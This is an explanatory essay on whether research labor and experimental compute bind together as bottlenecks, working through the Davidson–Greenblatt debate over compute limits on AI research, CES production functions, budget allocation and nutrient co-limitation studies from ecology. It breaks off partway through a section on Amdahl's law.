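# Do several bottlenecks usually bind at the same time in scientific research?

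## The coincidence claim and the terms needed to test it

Scientific research uses two broad kinds of input. Research labor is the thinking, designing, coding and analysis that people or AI systems do. Experimental throughput is the number of informative experiments that a laboratory or company can complete in a given time with the equipment, materials or computing power it has. An input is a bottleneck, or "binds", when a shortage of it holds back results. A funder choosing between more scientists and more instruments needs to know which input binds, or whether both do. People who forecast how fast AI research will move once AI systems do most of the labor disagree about the same question.

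Tom Davidson set out the AI version in a research note for the organization Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. Davidson thought the best objection to the idea concerned research compute, the computing power used for experiments in AI research rather than for final training runs or serving customers. Researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many. To quantify the objection, Davidson used a standard economic formula and assumed that a one percent increase in either labor or compute would speed up progress by half a percent.

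Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that assumption in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's post. He wrote that such evenly balanced returns would be "an astonishing coincidence" because compute was growing much faster than labor.

### Greenblatt's argument

Since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude, a factor of a hundred million. The number of people doing frontier research had grown by three or four. Greenblatt put the growth in labor nearer to two orders of magnitude, after allowing for quality and for the losses from many people working in parallel. The ratio of compute to labor had therefore risen by a factor of between ten thousand and a million.

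If compute and labor substitute poorly for each other, a shift that large should have moved the field from being limited by compute to being limited by labor, with only a short balanced period in between. If that balance came in 2025, extra researchers in 2012 would have achieved almost nothing, which did not seem quite right to Greenblatt. He thought it obvious that extra labor would still have helped three or four years earlier, when companies had about a hundredth of their current compute. But if so, poor substitution implies that companies now have too few people to use the compute they have added since, and that adding labor alone could speed up progress more than a hundredfold. It also implies that companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, which seemed very false to Greenblatt.

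He backed this up with thought experiments. In one, a company has today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times slower. Someone in Bob's world could apply Davidson's formula with the same parameters and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times faster. Yet the real world already makes progress far more than four times faster than Bob could. In another, the company has today's staff, but its only computing power is one person with an abacus. Because the formula treats its two inputs symmetrically, someone using it there would expect only a fourfold gain from modern chips.

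The third case is less extreme. A company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its staff are aliens whose brains run ten times slower and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guessed that it would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff think ten times faster than OpenAI's, and are all as good as OpenAI's best researcher, should progress ten times faster or more. Anyone who denies this has to believe that the returns to better labor run out at about the level human researchers happen to have reached.

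*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, soon gave the comparison more detail with three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to 10 million years of work by one H100 chip. NormalCorp, which resembles a future leading AI company, has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800, none better than the present median, and one week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all at the level of the world's hundred best, and fifty years. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its time to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is twenty times.

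These are intuitions, and the weak step is from "slower staff would hurt a lot" to "faster staff would help a lot". Greenblatt and Lifland give a counterexample themselves. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its crop, while a hundred times more water would add little. A company that has already balanced its spending on chips and salaries could be in the same position. They respond by returning to the historical argument that compute has changed by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, which in their view rules out a narrow range of inputs where neither compute nor labor is the bottleneck. The thought experiments therefore depend heavily on the historical argument and are much weaker if the history has another explanation.

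### Davidson's reply

Davidson defended the even weighting by arguing that both inputs must be worth a lot to AI companies, since they paid top researchers very high salaries and researchers kept asking for more compute. In the imagined cases, Bob's employer would have no reason to buy chips, because Bob could not use the ones he had, and the company with the abacus would have no reason to hire. It would be obvious in either case which input was scarce, so nobody could reasonably apply the formula with even weights. Davidson allowed that our own position might be a "weird empirical coincidence", but he thought the evidence on what companies want confirmed it.

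Another commenter doubted the part about salaries, arguing that pay was not that high and that well-known researchers help a company raise money regardless of their research. The commenter also argued that profits depend so steeply on having the best model that a tiny gain in research speed could justify a large salary. That last point makes pay a poor guide to how much researchers contribute, though it still implies that they contribute something. According to a later comment, salaries had come within a factor of ten of compute spending, at least at Meta.

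On the history Davidson gave ground. He called Greenblatt's point "pretty compelling" against the simple model in his post, and said that anyone who keeps that model should assume easier substitution than most economic estimates suggest. He also proposed a different model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Suppose an informative experiment has to use at least 1 percent of the compute of the company's largest training run. The number of such experiments the company can run is then

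E = 100 × (total compute) / (compute of the frontier training run).

A company whose total compute is ten times that of its largest run can run 1,000 such experiments. If total compute and the largest run both grow a thousandfold, that number stays the same. Davidson guessed that E had stayed level or shrunk a little over the past decade, while labor, adjusted for quality and crowding, had grown about tenfold. A tenfold shift is small enough that both inputs still matter even if they substitute poorly for each other. The model also explains the spending on compute, since a company has to buy far more each year to keep E level.

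Somewhat awkwardly, Davidson's original note had argued against this measure. He wrote that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen significantly in ten years, but algorithmic progress had not slowed. One reader replied that the number per company need not have fallen. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still devote half its training compute to 500 experiments, each at a thousandth of full scale.

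Greenblatt and Davidson returned to the question in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations*. Greenblatt found it a bit implausible that lessons from smaller but still very large experiments would fail to carry over. He added that a company that could run too few near-frontier experiments could aim lower, for a training run of about 10^25 operations. This might give up three orders of magnitude of training compute, which he equated with a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson agreed that this could work, but asked whether anyone could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting on systems the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which may have been too weak to give any signal.

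Davidson thought the case of the slow aliens was probably the strongest argument against his model, though not strong enough to refute it. On the near-frontier model, the aliens would have no use for more compute, because they could not write the code for the experiments they already had enough compute to run. He found this hard to believe, because they could let computers search through network designs automatically or run every experiment at full scale. Biological evolution also achieved a lot through enormous numbers of trials with almost no thought.

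Greenblatt offered a possible defense of a low limit on what labor can do. More compute might always help, while labor multiplies compute's effect only up to some cap. He called this somewhat plausible, but found it odd that a field that expanded both inputs in step would eventually get nothing from further labor. Davidson did not find that so odd, since past some point there may be no better experiment to design.

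### Two meanings of "both bind"

Much of this disagreement depends on what it means for two inputs to bind. A production function gives the output for each combination of inputs. Here the output is the pace of research progress, Y, and the inputs are research labor, L, and experiments, E. The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input increases by one percent and the other stays fixed.

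Under single limitation, output rises with more of one input but not with more of the other. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* comes close to this view by treating experimental compute as the bottleneck on AI research. Running an AI researcher takes compute away from experiments, so on this account a company should run copies of one only if their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers.

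"Both bind" can also refer to two kinds of co-limitation. In independent co-limitation, increasing either input alone raises output. In simultaneous co-limitation, output rises only when both inputs increase.

Which of these to expect depends on the shape of the production function. Take fixed proportions, where each experiment needs one unit of labor and nothing can replace it:

Y = min(L, E).

With 100 units of labor and capacity for 150 experiments, labor is the only limit. With 100 of each, adding ten units of either one alone does not raise output, but adding ten of both raises it by 10 percent. This is simultaneous co-limitation, and it occurs only when the two supplies are exactly equal. If outside forces set the supplies, equality would be a coincidence. Suppose the ratio of labor to experiments could lie anywhere between 1:100 and 100:1, with every order of magnitude equally likely.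 The chance that the two supplies are within 10 percent of each other is then about 2 percent. The coincidence claim is correct in this case, unless something keeps the supplies close to each other, as a manager dividing one budget between them might.

With smooth production functions, by contrast, independent co-limitation is the normal case and needs no coincidence. If researchers with few experiments can design each one more carefully, and researchers with many can test ideas they would otherwise have had to think through, then a little more of either input always helps a little. But because even an output elasticity of 0.001 meets the definition, independent co-limitation tells us little by itself. It is more useful to ask whether both elasticities are large.

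Davidson's evidence from salaries and compute requests counts against single limitation, but it is consistent with both kinds of co-limitation. A company that needed researchers and chips in fixed proportions, and had them in exactly those proportions, would also bid for both at once because it would be planning to add both.

### Substitution and the ceiling

The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how readily one input replaces another when relative prices change. If σ is 0.5 and researchers become 10 percent more expensive relative to experiments, a cost-minimizing laboratory will run about 5 percent more experiments per researcher. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the objection to a software intelligence explosion depend on this distinction: if labor and research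 compute are complements, growth in AI labor stalls as compute runs short.

Davidson's formula is the CES function, a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The weight on experiments is α, and ρ governs substitution. Measure both inputs in units of their present supply, so that E = L = 1 and therefore Y = 1. The output elasticity of experiments is

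αE^ρ / [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ],

which at this starting point is simply α. The elasticity of labor is 1 − α. Davidson's choice of α = 0.5 is thus the balance that Greenblatt objected to.

Now hold E at 1 and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the labor term vanishes. What remains is the ceiling, the greatest speed-up available from unlimited labor while experiments stay fixed:

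ceiling = α^(1/ρ).

The research group Epoch AI took ρ = −0.4 from a study of manufacturing. With that value and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, a little above Greenblatt's "four times" for Bob. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32. The table shows results for several values of ρ when α = 0.5. Its last column shows how far the ratio of labor to experiments can move from today's before one of the two output elasticities drops below 0.1.

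| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 100 times the labor | Ceiling | Ratios at which both elasticities are at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (fixed proportions) | 0 | 1 | 1 | none |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1:9 to 9:1 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 1:243 to 243:1 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | about 1:59,000 to 59,000:1 |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 10 | none | all |

Even with a ceiling as low as 5.7, labor and experiments can differ by a factor of more than two hundred in either direction and both will still matter noticeably. It therefore doesn't take an astonishing coincidence for both to matter at the same time.

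It is not wide enough for Greenblatt's history, however. If the elasticities were equal in 2025 and compute had grown between ten thousand and a million times faster than labor, then with ρ = −0.4 the elasticity of labor in 2012 was between 0.004 and 0.024. Doubling the number of researchers would have sped up the field by less than 2 percent. With ρ = −0.2 the elasticity is between 0.06 and 0.14, which is easier to believe, and Davidson moved in that direction. If we count near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, labor has grown about ten times faster than experiments, and its elasticity a decade ago was about 0.7 even with ρ = −0.4. Greenblatt's historical argument is therefore strong if raw compute is the right input to count, but weak if near-frontier experiments are.

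The formula also covers Bob's case. If labor falls to one ten-thousandth of today's level and ρ = −0.4, progress slows by a factor of about 1,900. The elasticity of experiments falls to about 0.025, and the ceiling relative to that slower rate is above 10,000. Someone in Bob's world who used α = 0.5 would be using the wrong weight, as Davidson said. The ceiling in our own world also depends heavily on α. With ρ = −0.4, it is about 2.4 if α is 0.7 and about 20 if α is 0.3.

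### What different kinds of evidence can test

The claim that an exact balance is improbable is about what determines the supplies of labor and experiments. Records of how companies and laboratories set their budgets can help test it, because people who can move money between the two do not end up with a random ratio.

The claim that only one input currently matters is a claim about output elasticities. A sudden change in the number of researchers, with equipment unchanged, can be used to estimate the elasticity of labor. Learning whether both inputs bind requires a separate shock to equipment, preferably in the same field. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes a cleaner test for AI, in which companies would randomly assign compute budgets to research teams. Case histories of laboratories can show which step held up a project at a given moment and whether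 relieving one shortage was enough to let it proceed, but they seldom provide an estimate of either elasticity.

Whether a balance can survive a large change in the ratio of inputs depends on σ, which economists estimate from prices and quantities. An estimate of σ measures how fast the elasticities shift as the ratio of inputs changes, but not their present values, so a low σ is compatible with labor alone binding today, compute alone binding, or both. Calculating the ceiling requires both σ and α, and the formula must also hold far outside the data. Davidson points out that the usual estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would increase labor by several orders of magnitude.

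## Theory: why budget choices can make two limits bind together

The argument that two limits would bind together only by coincidence is most convincing when outside forces set the supplies of labor and experiments. But laboratories buy most of what they use, so a director who sees instruments standing idle for lack of staff can order fewer instruments next year and hire more people instead.

### Equal returns on the last dollar

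Suppose a laboratory pays w for a unit of research labor and r for an experiment. The marginal product of labor, MP_L, is the extra output from one more unit of labor, and MP_E is the extra output from one more experiment. A dollar of salary buys 1/w units of labor, so it adds MP_L/w to output. A dollar spent on experiments adds MP_E/r. If the dollar of salary adds more, the laboratory can raise its output at no cost by moving money from experiments to salaries. As it does so, labor becomes more plentiful and each further hire adds less, until

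MP_L / w = MP_E / r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use this rule to get from a company's accounts to its output elasticities. The output elasticity of labor is MP_L × L/Y, and that of experiments is MP_E × E/Y. Under the rule, marginal products are proportional to prices, so

(elasticity of labor) / (elasticity of experiments) = wL / rE.

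The right-hand side is spending on labor divided by spending on experiments. If doubling both inputs doubles output, the two elasticities add up to 1, and each equals that input's share of spending. For example, a laboratory that spends $6 million on salaries and $4 million on experiments has an elasticity of 0.6 for labor and 0.4 for experiments. One percent more labor costs $60,000 and raises output by 0.6 percent, while one percent more experiments costs $40,000 and raises output by 0.4 percent. If doubling both inputs less than doubles output, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, both elasticities shrink but their ratio stays the same.

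So a laboratory that spends heavily but sensibly on both inputs has two substantial elasticities as a result of its own choices. The rule doesn't make them equal, though. If such a laboratory spends 1 percent of its budget on glassware, the elasticity for glassware is about 0.01.

With fixed proportions, Y = min(L, E), output equals the smaller of labor and experiments, so a laboratory gets the most from its budget by buying equal amounts of both. With $200 to spend and a price of $1 for each input, it buys 100 of each. If it bought 101 units of labor and 99 experiments, it would produce only 99 units of output. If labor cost $3 instead, it would buy 50 of each. Random amounts would almost never match, but a laboratory that plans its spending this way matches them at any prices, so both inputs limit output at once, which is called simultaneous co-limitation.

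It doesn't even need to control both supplies. If the number of researchers is fixed and the laboratory can buy as many experiments as it wants, it will stop buying when experiments match researchers. (This assumes that research is worth its cost. If it isn't, the laboratory will stop sooner.)

This laboratory, which uses its inputs in fixed proportions, and one with a smooth production function could both spend half their money on each input, so their accounts alone wouldn't show which was which. But if a donor provided 10 percent more labor, output would rise by about 5 percent in the laboratory with the smooth function (with ρ = −0.4) and not at all in this one. If 10 percent of the staff left, output would fall by about 5 percent with the smooth function and by 10 percent with fixed proportions.

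### What happens when compute gets cheaper

The rule also predicts how a budget should respond to prices, which makes it possible to test. With the CES function from Davidson's note, and equal weights on the two inputs, the cheapest combination satisfies

E/L = (w/r)^σ.

Suppose a company at first spends equal amounts on researchers and research compute, ρ = −0.4 (so σ is 0.714), and every experiment needs the same amount of compute as before. If the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was while salaries stay the same, compute per researcher rises by a factor of 10^0.714, or about 5.2. Spending on compute per researcher then falls to 5.2/10, or about 52 percent, of what it was, and compute's share of total spending falls from 50 percent to 0.52/1.52, or about 34 percent.

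| ρ | σ | Growth in compute per researcher after a tenfold price fall | Compute's share of spending after a tenfold fall | After a 10,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (fixed proportions) | 0 | none | 9% | 0.01% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 24% | 1% |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.2 times | 34% | 7% |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.8 times | 41% | 18% |
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 10 times | 50% | 50% |

Greenblatt had this prediction in mind when he objected that poor substitution implies a shrinking share of spending on compute. If a company manages its budget well and compute's share holds steady or rises, then either substitution is easier than the prediction assumes or the price of an experiment has not fallen with the price of compute. We would expect the second from Davidson's near-frontier measure. If chips become ten times cheaper per operation but an informative experiment needs ten times as many operations,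 an experiment costs the same as before and the company has no reason to change how it splits its budget.

Budget choice doesn't fully answer Greenblatt's argument, because one can still ask why relative prices happen to be at a level where both inputs take a large share of spending. With ρ = −0.4, both shares stay above 10 percent as long as relative prices are within a factor of about 2,200, in either direction, of the level at which spending is equal. That range is wide, but relative prices would leave it if one input kept getting cheaper relative to the other for long enough.

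We can also apply the formula in reverse to his estimate that the ratio of compute to labor has risen at least ten thousandfold since 2012. If ρ = −0.4, the price of compute relative to salaries would have had to fall at least 400,000-fold for cheaper compute alone to lead companies to choose such a ratio. It did not fall nearly that much. Even if σ were 1, it would have had to fall ten thousandfold. So if companies were choosing sensibly, something else must have raised the amount of compute that a researcher could put to good use. Larger experiments are the obvious candidate, which counts in favor of Davidson's way of measuring.

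### Choosing projects to fit the supplies

A laboratory that cannot change its supplies of labor and experiments can still change what it works on. Suppose it has two kinds of project. Project A uses 3 units of labor and 1 of experiments, project B uses 1 of labor and 3 of experiments, and each project is worth 4. Neither input can replace the other, so a shortage of either stops the project.

With 12 units of each input, the laboratory could do four A projects, which would use all the labor, leave 8 units of experiments unused and be worth 16. The best plan is three projects of each type, which uses all of both inputs and is worth 24.

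Now suppose that the supply of experiments rises to 20 while labor stays at 12. The laboratory should switch to two A projects and six B projects. This again uses everything, and it is worth 32. In general, with L units of labor and E of experiments, the best plan contains

(3L − E)/8 of project A and (3E − L)/8 of project B,

and is worth L + E. One more unit of either input alone therefore adds 1, provided that the laboratory can do part of a project or is large enough for rounding not to matter. Both inputs bind, independently, as long as neither number of projects is negative. That holds for every ratio of labor to experiments between 1/3 and 3. Outside this range the laboratory does only one kind of project, and only one input binds.

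If the ratio were random, with every order of magnitude between 1:100 and 100:1 equally likely, it would fall in this range about 24 percent of the time. With a single kind of project and fixed proportions, the chance of a near match is only about 2 percent. Adding projects that need ten units of one input for each unit of the other, and that are equally valuable for the inputs they use, raises it to 50 percent. So variety in the available projects can have much of the effect that smooth substitution has in the CES function.

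Both limits bind only if the projects are of roughly comparable value. If B were worth less than a third as much as A, the laboratory with 12 units of each input would do only A projects, so labor alone would bind and some experimental capacity would go unused. A field where one line of work is far more valuable than the rest fits the coincidence argument better than a field with many good options.

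### The same dispute in ecology

Ecologists have argued for decades over a very similar question, which they can test with fertilizer. Their traditional view, Liebig's law of the minimum, is that only the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses* (Farrior, Tilman and colleagues, 2013) explains that an environment is unlikely to supply resources in exactly the proportions plants need, so one of them will always be the limit. This is the coincidence argument applied to soil. The paper also gives the standard reply, which is that a plant limited by only one resource is putting too much effort into capturing the others and would grow faster if it shifted some of that effort to the limiting one.

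Bloom, Chapin and Mooney developed that reply in *Resource Limitation in Plants* (1985). They compared a plant to a business firm, according to *Biomass Allocation of Stoloniferous and Rhizomatous Plant in Response to Resource Availability*. The plant uses carbon to grow leaves, which capture light, and roots, which capture water and nutrients. It should divide the carbon so that all the resources it needs limit growth equally, because otherwise some carbon goes toward capturing resources it can't use. *Global Assessment of Environmental and Plant‐Trait Influences on Root* reports that experiments have upheld the theory's predictions, at least qualitatively. A rival theory, in which a plant's size largely determines the proportions of leaf and root, also has support, according to *Shifts in Biomass Allocation and Trait Correlations*.

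To find out which nutrients limit growth, researchers give some plots nitrogen, some phosphorus, some both and some neither. In *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011) collected 641 such studies from land, lakes and seas. They counted a treatment as having an effect if it raised plant biomass by at least 38.5 percent, a threshold chosen to match conventional tests of statistical significance.

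| What raised biomass | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only both nutrients together (simultaneous co-limitation) | 114 | 18% |
| Either nutrient alone (independent co-limitation) | 65 | 10% |
| One nutrient alone, and the other only after it (serial limitation) | 141 | 22% |
| One nutrient only | 95 | 15% |
| Neither | 131 | 20% |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% |

Strict co-limitation (the first two rows) accounts for 28 percent of the studies, and a single nutrient was the immediate limit in 37 percent. Two nutrients therefore bind together too often for it to be a rare accident, but not in most cases. In serial limitation, the second shortage appears as soon as someone relieves the first. A laboratory in that position would gain from new instruments only after it had hired the people to run them.

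The shares depend a good deal on the threshold. When Harpole and colleagues raised it from 5 percent to more than 200 percent, strict co-limitation fell from about 40 percent of studies to about 25 percent. They found many more cases of independent co-limitation at low thresholds. The CES function shows why. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, doubling either input raises output by 38 percent, and doubling both raises it by 100 percent. Under the 38.5 percent threshold, this system would appear to respond only to both inputs together, even though each one raises output by itself.

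If co-limitation required a coincidental balance of nutrients in the environment, it should occur mostly where the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus is close to what plants need. Harpole and colleagues found no such pattern, but their measurements included nitrogen and phosphorus in forms that plants cannot take up, which weakens this evidence.

A process much like project choice may explain some of these results. Danger and colleagues (2008), in *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?*, combined a theoretical model with experiments on bacteria. A single species has fairly rigid needs, but a community can adjust to the available resources, without any organism planning it, as some species become more common and others decline. They found that this adjustment leads to co-limitation and depends on how diverse the community is.

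Newer field experiments have also found frequent co-limitation. Fay, Gherardi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactions among nutrients govern the global grassland biomass–precipitation relationship*, fertilized 71 grasslands on six continents for between 4 and 14 years. Nitrogen alone raised average biomass by 23 percent, phosphorus alone by 6 percent and the two together by 43 percent. The effects of the two nutrients added up in 21 grasslands, and the joint effect was larger than the sum in 15, a group that could include serial limitation. Only one nutrient limited biomass in 16, and neither did in another 15. *Co-limitation of N and P is more prevalent in the Qinghai-Tibetan Plateau* found that independent co-limitation was more common there than limitation by either nutrient alone.

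Potassium and micronutrients, the third treatment in the grassland experiment, had no detectable effect on average. The plants may still have been well balanced. Gleeson and Tilman (1992), in *Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis*, argued that even if plants make all resources limiting at once, fertilizer experiments are unlikely to show strong responses to all of them. The response to a nutrient depends partly on how much growth the plant must devote to acquiring it, just as glassware has a small elasticity because it takes a small share of the budget.

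The open ocean looks more like Liebig's law. *Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) found that nitrogen was the primary limit on microscopic algae in 39 percent of experiments and iron in 32 percent. The two were jointly limiting in only 9 percent, often in waters between the nitrogen-limited and iron-limited regions. Currents and windblown dust set these supplies, so the pattern is roughly what we would expect from the coincidence argument. Even so, a second nutrient was often close to limiting. Average growth was 0.20 per day with one added nutrient, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three, although this increase was partly because researchers had tested more combinations in warmer water.

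Whether several limits bind together also depends on the period considered. Farrior and colleagues added nitrogen and water to 36 grassland plots in Minnesota. Nitrogen increased leaf mass, but water did not. Water increased fine-root mass, mainly where nitrogen was scarce. Neither Liebig's law nor perfect balancing could explain all of these results. The paper's model explains them by letting the limit change over the season: water limits growth in dry spells, and light and nitrogen limit it after rain. Only one resource may bind at any given moment, but over the whole season all of them do. Similarly, if a laboratory waits for an instrument in March and an analyst in June, both limits bind over the year, but not on the same day.

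None of these percentages carries over to laboratories. Over a very large number of generations, natural selection has shaped how plants divide their carbon, while research managers have had far fewer chances to improve how they divide their budgets. Even for plants, *Distal to proximal* warns that theories based on optimal allocation may fail under novel conditions, and research done mostly by AI would be novel. Ecology does show that the argument from improbable proportions cannot settle the matter by itself, because the same argument was just as plausible for nitrogen and phosphorus and was wrong in a large minority of cases.

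The experimental design from ecology does carry over to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Ecologists make the same comparisons with nitrogen, phosphorus, and the two together. Managers' guesses are less reliable than ecologists' measurements of how much grass grew, but collecting them costs far less than running a randomized experiment.

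### When the balance fails

The budget argument so far assumes that laboratories know what their inputs are worth and can act on that knowledge. Models of AI research often make the same assumption. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, a profit-maximizing developer allocates labor and compute to maximize research output, though the model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute. Real laboratories depart from this assumption in several ways.

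Hiring takes months, and a new building or data center can take years. Suppose the best ratio of experiments to labor triples every year, and a laboratory that didn't foresee this needs two years to respond. Its ratio will be off by a factor of nine. With fixed proportions, experiments would be the only limit. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the elasticities would be 0.71 for experiments and 0.29 for labor, so both would still matter. Delays easily upset an exact match, but only a very long delay or a very fast change would make one input nearly useless.

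Some adjustments are also much faster than construction. AI systems that write code run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a company can shift computing power between the two by reassigning chips it already owns. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that a company can make a large change quickly, though not whether the new split was the right one.

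Top researchers are scarce, and money only partly fixes that. To attract more of them, a company may have to raise the pay of those it already has, so an extra researcher costs more than one salary. If pay has to rise by 1 percent to attract 1 percent more researchers, hiring one more costs twice the salary. A company that spends equally on labor and experiments would then have elasticities of about 0.67 for labor and 0.33 for experiments, so labor's half of the spending would understate how much the company needs researchers.

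Restricted grants cause a different problem, because the laboratory can't choose how to split its money. Suppose it would like to divide $200,000 evenly, but its funders have set aside $150,000 for experiments and $50,000 for salaries. If a unit of either input costs $1,000, it can buy 150 experiments and 50 units of labor. If every project needs equal amounts of both, 100 of those experiments are useless and labor is the only limit. But if the laboratory can choose between projects A and B, it can do fifty B projects, each using three experiments and one unit of labor, and use everything. A larger share for experiments would leave some of them idle.

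Managers also make mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company does not choose its inputs perfectly, its spending shares reflect what it *believes* about their value. Competition may not correct mistaken beliefs, because moderate errors reduce output only slightly. Suppose a company gives labor and experiments equal weight when the true weight on experiments is 0.7. With ρ = −0.4 and equal prices, it should spend about 65 percent of its budget on experiments. If it spends 50 percent instead, it loses only about 6 percent of its output, which would be hard to notice because research output is difficult to measure. But anyone who used the company's spending shares to estimate elasticities would get 0.5 for experiments instead of 0.7. Spending shares are therefore decent evidence that both inputs matter, but rather poor evidence of how much each one matters.

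The most serious problem for the balancing argument is that AI researchers would make labor suddenly cheaper. Suppose that a company spends equally on labor and experiments, that ρ = −0.4, and that labor then becomes a hundred times cheaper. At first the company can't get more experimental capacity, so the same payroll buys a hundred times as much labor. Research speeds up by a factor of 3.9. The elasticity of labor drops to 0.14 and that of experiments rises to 0.86, although the company still spends equally on both. The last dollar spent on experiments now adds about six times as much to research as the last dollar spent on labor.

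When the company can rebalance, it cuts labor to 21 percent of its spending. It then has 42 times its original labor and 1.6 times its original experiments, and progress is 4.9 times as fast. If the two inputs must be used in fixed proportions, the company loses far more progress while it waits to rebalance. Cheap labor doesn't speed up progress until new capacity arrives, because only experiments bind. Afterward the company can roughly double both inputs, mainly by spending its old payroll on experiments, and the two bind together again.

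This recovery depends on other companies not trying the same thing. One company can outbid its rivals for chips, but if the total number is fixed for some years, they cannot all have more. Their bids raise the price of compute until each company wants only the chips it already has. Every budget then satisfies the equal-returns rule, with 86 percent of spending going to compute, but no company runs more experiments than before. Labor's elasticity stays at 0.14 however well each company allocates its budget.

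## Theory: chains of research steps, O-ring production and Baumol effects

The CES function treats labor and experiments as two quantities that a laboratory uses at the same time, but most research proceeds in steps. Someone designs an experiment, an instrument runs it, someone analyzes the results, and the next design depends on what they found. The number of steps that limit output depends on how the steps are linked, so it can differ between two laboratories with the same staff and equipment.

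### One project and many projects

Suppose designing an experiment takes two days and running it takes three. A laboratory with a single project, in which each design builds on the last result, completes a round every five days. Cutting a day from either step shortens the round to four days, so the project moves 25 percent faster. Each step limits the project in proportion to the time it takes, so the output elasticity is 0.4 for the speed of design and 0.6 for the speed of experiments. This is independent co-limitation, which doesn't depend on any balance between the steps.

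Now suppose the laboratory has many unrelated projects, one design team and one instrument. The team can design the next experiment while the instrument runs the current one. The laboratory finishes a project every three days because each experiment takes three days. Faster design doesn't raise output, but cutting the experiment to two days raises it by half. If the experiment takes less than the two days needed for design, design becomes the only limit. Both steps bind together only if they take exactly the same time, so the coincidence claim is right here.

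Both cases fit the CES function. When the times of the steps add up, ρ is −1 and σ is 0.5. When the slower step alone sets the rate, the steps combine in fixed proportions and σ is 0. With the same people and the same instrument, σ can therefore be 0.5 if we measure how soon one project will finish, or 0 if we measure how many unrelated projects will finish in a year.

### Random delays and moving bottlenecks

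Eliyahu Goldratt, a physicist who became a management writer, based his theory of constraints on the case with many projects. He introduced it in *The Goal*, a 1984 novel about a failing factory. He advised managers to find the one step that limits the whole plant, keep it busy, make every other step follow its pace, and only then pay to expand it. On this view, a plant normally has one constraint at a time, and once managers relieve it, another step becomes the constraint and the search starts again.

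Random delays alone can change which step is the bottleneck. Suppose that design and experiment still take two and three days on average, but the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long, and the designers cannot start a new project until the instrument is free to take the one they have just designed. Each round then lasts as long as the slower of the two steps, which is 3.8 days on average. Design is the slower step in 40 percent of rounds, even though it is faster on average.

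A queue of finished designs changes this, because the instrument can keep working while the designers are stuck:

| Finished designs that can wait | Average days per project | Output elasticity of design speed | Output elasticity of experiment speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Any number, with no random delays | 3.0 | 0 | 1 |

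Both steps matter a good deal when there is no queue, but the instrument is almost the only limit when the queue has room for ten designs. Queues do more harm in research than in a factory, because a design that waits behind ten others was made before their results were known. A laboratory that keeps its queue short for this reason will have more than one limiting step.

Production engineers have tried to measure how the bottleneck moves between machines. In 2002, Roser, Nakano and Tanaka of Toyota's central research laboratories proposed that the bottleneck at any moment is the machine that has been working longest without a pause. When its working period overlaps with the next bottleneck's, they count both machines as bottlenecks during the overlap. Their method therefore measures the share of time each machine is a bottleneck instead of picking one machine for the whole day.

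### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can run in parallel, so the rest of the program limits the gain. The formula that now bears his name applies to any sequence of steps. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

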